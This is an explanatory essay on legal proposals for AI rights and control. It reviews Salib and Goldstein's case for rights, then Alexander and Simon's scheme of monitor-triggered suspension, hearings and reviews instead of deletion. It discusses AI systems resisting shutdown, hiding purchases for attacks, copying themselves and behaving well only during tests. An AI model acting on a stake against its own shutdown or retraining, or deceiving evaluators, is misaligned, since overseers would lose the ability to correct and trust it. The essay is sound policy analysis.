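Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving their own abilities without human oversight. Systems might also have to report how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to privacy or reproduction, partly because a system that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber people. Such rules would be easier to enforce if AI systems owned property, because courts could then fine them. But a system capable of planning a secret attack might also be able to hide its purchases.

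People might also find it hard to withdraw the rights if the scheme went wrong. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite to withdraw them after an AI system did something terrible. This weakens their argument, because an AI system that expects humans to cancel its rights in a crisis has less reason to rely on those rights.

The rule for tigers suggests a simpler policy: forbid people to build systems they cannot control. Salib and Goldstein accept that this might be wise but doubt that governments will manage it. Their case for rights is therefore strongest if such systems are built anyway. That case depends heavily on the system's agency, since a boiler cannot respond to an offer, but not on whether the system feels anything.

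### The worry about the off-switch

Alexander and Simon ask what the law should do if some future AI systems deserved the kind of legal personality that human beings have. They think that to qualify, a system might need to reason, govern itself, keep the same identity over time, be sentient or conscious, act morally and keep promises. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would. A sentient system without the other abilities might receive only the protection that welfare law gives animals.

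They are responding to a fear that rights would stop people from shutting down a dangerous system, which they attribute to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends AI rights elsewhere, warns in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protection would interfere with shutting AI systems down, testing them, confining them and modifying them against their will. The combined interests of many AI systems could also outweigh those of a smaller number of humans.

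Alexander and Simon reply that switching a system off need not destroy it. If the owner saves its weights (the numbers set by training) and current state, someone can restart it later. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continue existing, comparable to a human's right to life. Permanent deletion would violate this right, but suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, which the law may limit for good reasons.

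### Quarantine and commitment

American law already lets the authorities confine people who have committed no crime. They can quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, or commit someone to a hospital if mental illness makes that person dangerous. *Addington v. Texas* (1979) requires "clear and convincing" evidence for commitment. For quarantine, Alexander and Simon cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), although that case concerned a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination. Under *Jacobson*, a state may limit a person's freedom to protect public health, but the ruling does not establish how long the state may detain anyone.

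To decide what procedure such a person should receive, American courts weigh three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the procedure is to make a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would help
3. how important the government's purpose is.

Alexander and Simon would apply the same test to AI persons. A trusted AI system that was not itself a person would watch them for signs of danger and immediately suspend any suspect. For this role they suggest Scientist AI, which Bengio himself has proposed and which would be good at solving problems but have few goals of its own. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the suspended system. An agent the system had chosen in advance would represent it, since it could not speak for itself.

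Suspending first and holding the hearing afterwards answers part of the worry about shutdown, since an AI system could do a great deal of harm while lawyers argued. It also means that the monitor will sometimes suspend harmless systems. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 AI persons are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would suspend

- 9 dangerous systems
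- 0.01 × 9,990, or about 100, harmless systems.

More than nine in ten of the suspended systems would be harmless. Deleting them all would destroy about 100 innocent persons to stop 9 dangerous ones, whereas the board could correct most of the mistaken suspensions. The monitor could therefore be reliable enough to justify suspension but far too unreliable to justify deletion.

Suspension might even be easier to justify than quarantine. A person in quarantine experiences the confinement and ages, whereas Alexander and Simon expect a suspended system to experience nothing. The system could still lose future opportunities, contrary to their claim, because the world would change while it was off. For example, a companion robot's owner might die during the ten years before it was restarted.

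Suspending a system forever would amount to deleting it, so Alexander and Simon want regular reviews. At these, the government might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy. It might also have to pay for research into such techniques. The reviews and research could be expensive, but storing a system need not be. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

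### Would a promise not to delete help?

Alexander and Simon also argue that a legal guarantee of being restarted could make AI systems less likely to resist being switched off. Salib and Goldstein are sceptical of such guarantees because humans would have a reason to break them. Storage is cheap, which makes this promise easier to keep than a promise to let the system run. But the promise would matter more to a system that wanted to survive than to one that wanted to finish a task. A system trying to get a candidate elected next month, for example, would have little reason to cooperate in exchange for being restarted in a year.

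The proposal is weaker on testing and retraining than on shutdown. If each copy of a system were a person, researchers might need its consent for experiments like Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 attack. Retraining could change a system's values, and Alexander and Simon compare it to compulsory psychiatric treatment, which they say courts should examine very closely.

They add that a system nobody could make moral would probably not count as a person, so no right would protect it from deletion. This exception covers some of the most dangerous systems, but it would be hard to apply to one that had learned to behave well during tests.

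The table compares the legal position of three kinds of dangerous system. The middle column is based on the assumption that legislators would give sentient AI systems the kind of protection that animals have now.

| Measure | Ordinary property | Protected like an animal | A person, on Alexander and Simon's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending it | Allowed | Allowed, without unnecessary suffering | Allowed, with a hearing and regular reviews |
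| Retraining it | Allowed | Allowed, without unnecessary suffering | Allowed only under close scrutiny by courts |
| Deleting it permanently | Allowed | Probably allowed, if humane | Comparable to the death penalty |

Sentience could therefore limit how people control a dangerous AI system, especially if it helped to make the system a person, but it would not remove the reason for control. Alexander and Simon's research group, the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, compares a mandatory off-switch to jail. Quarantine is a closer comparison because the patient has done nothing wrong. Because patients can suffer, the authorities owe them food, medical care and release once the danger has passed, but the capacity to suffer does not make their disease less infectious.
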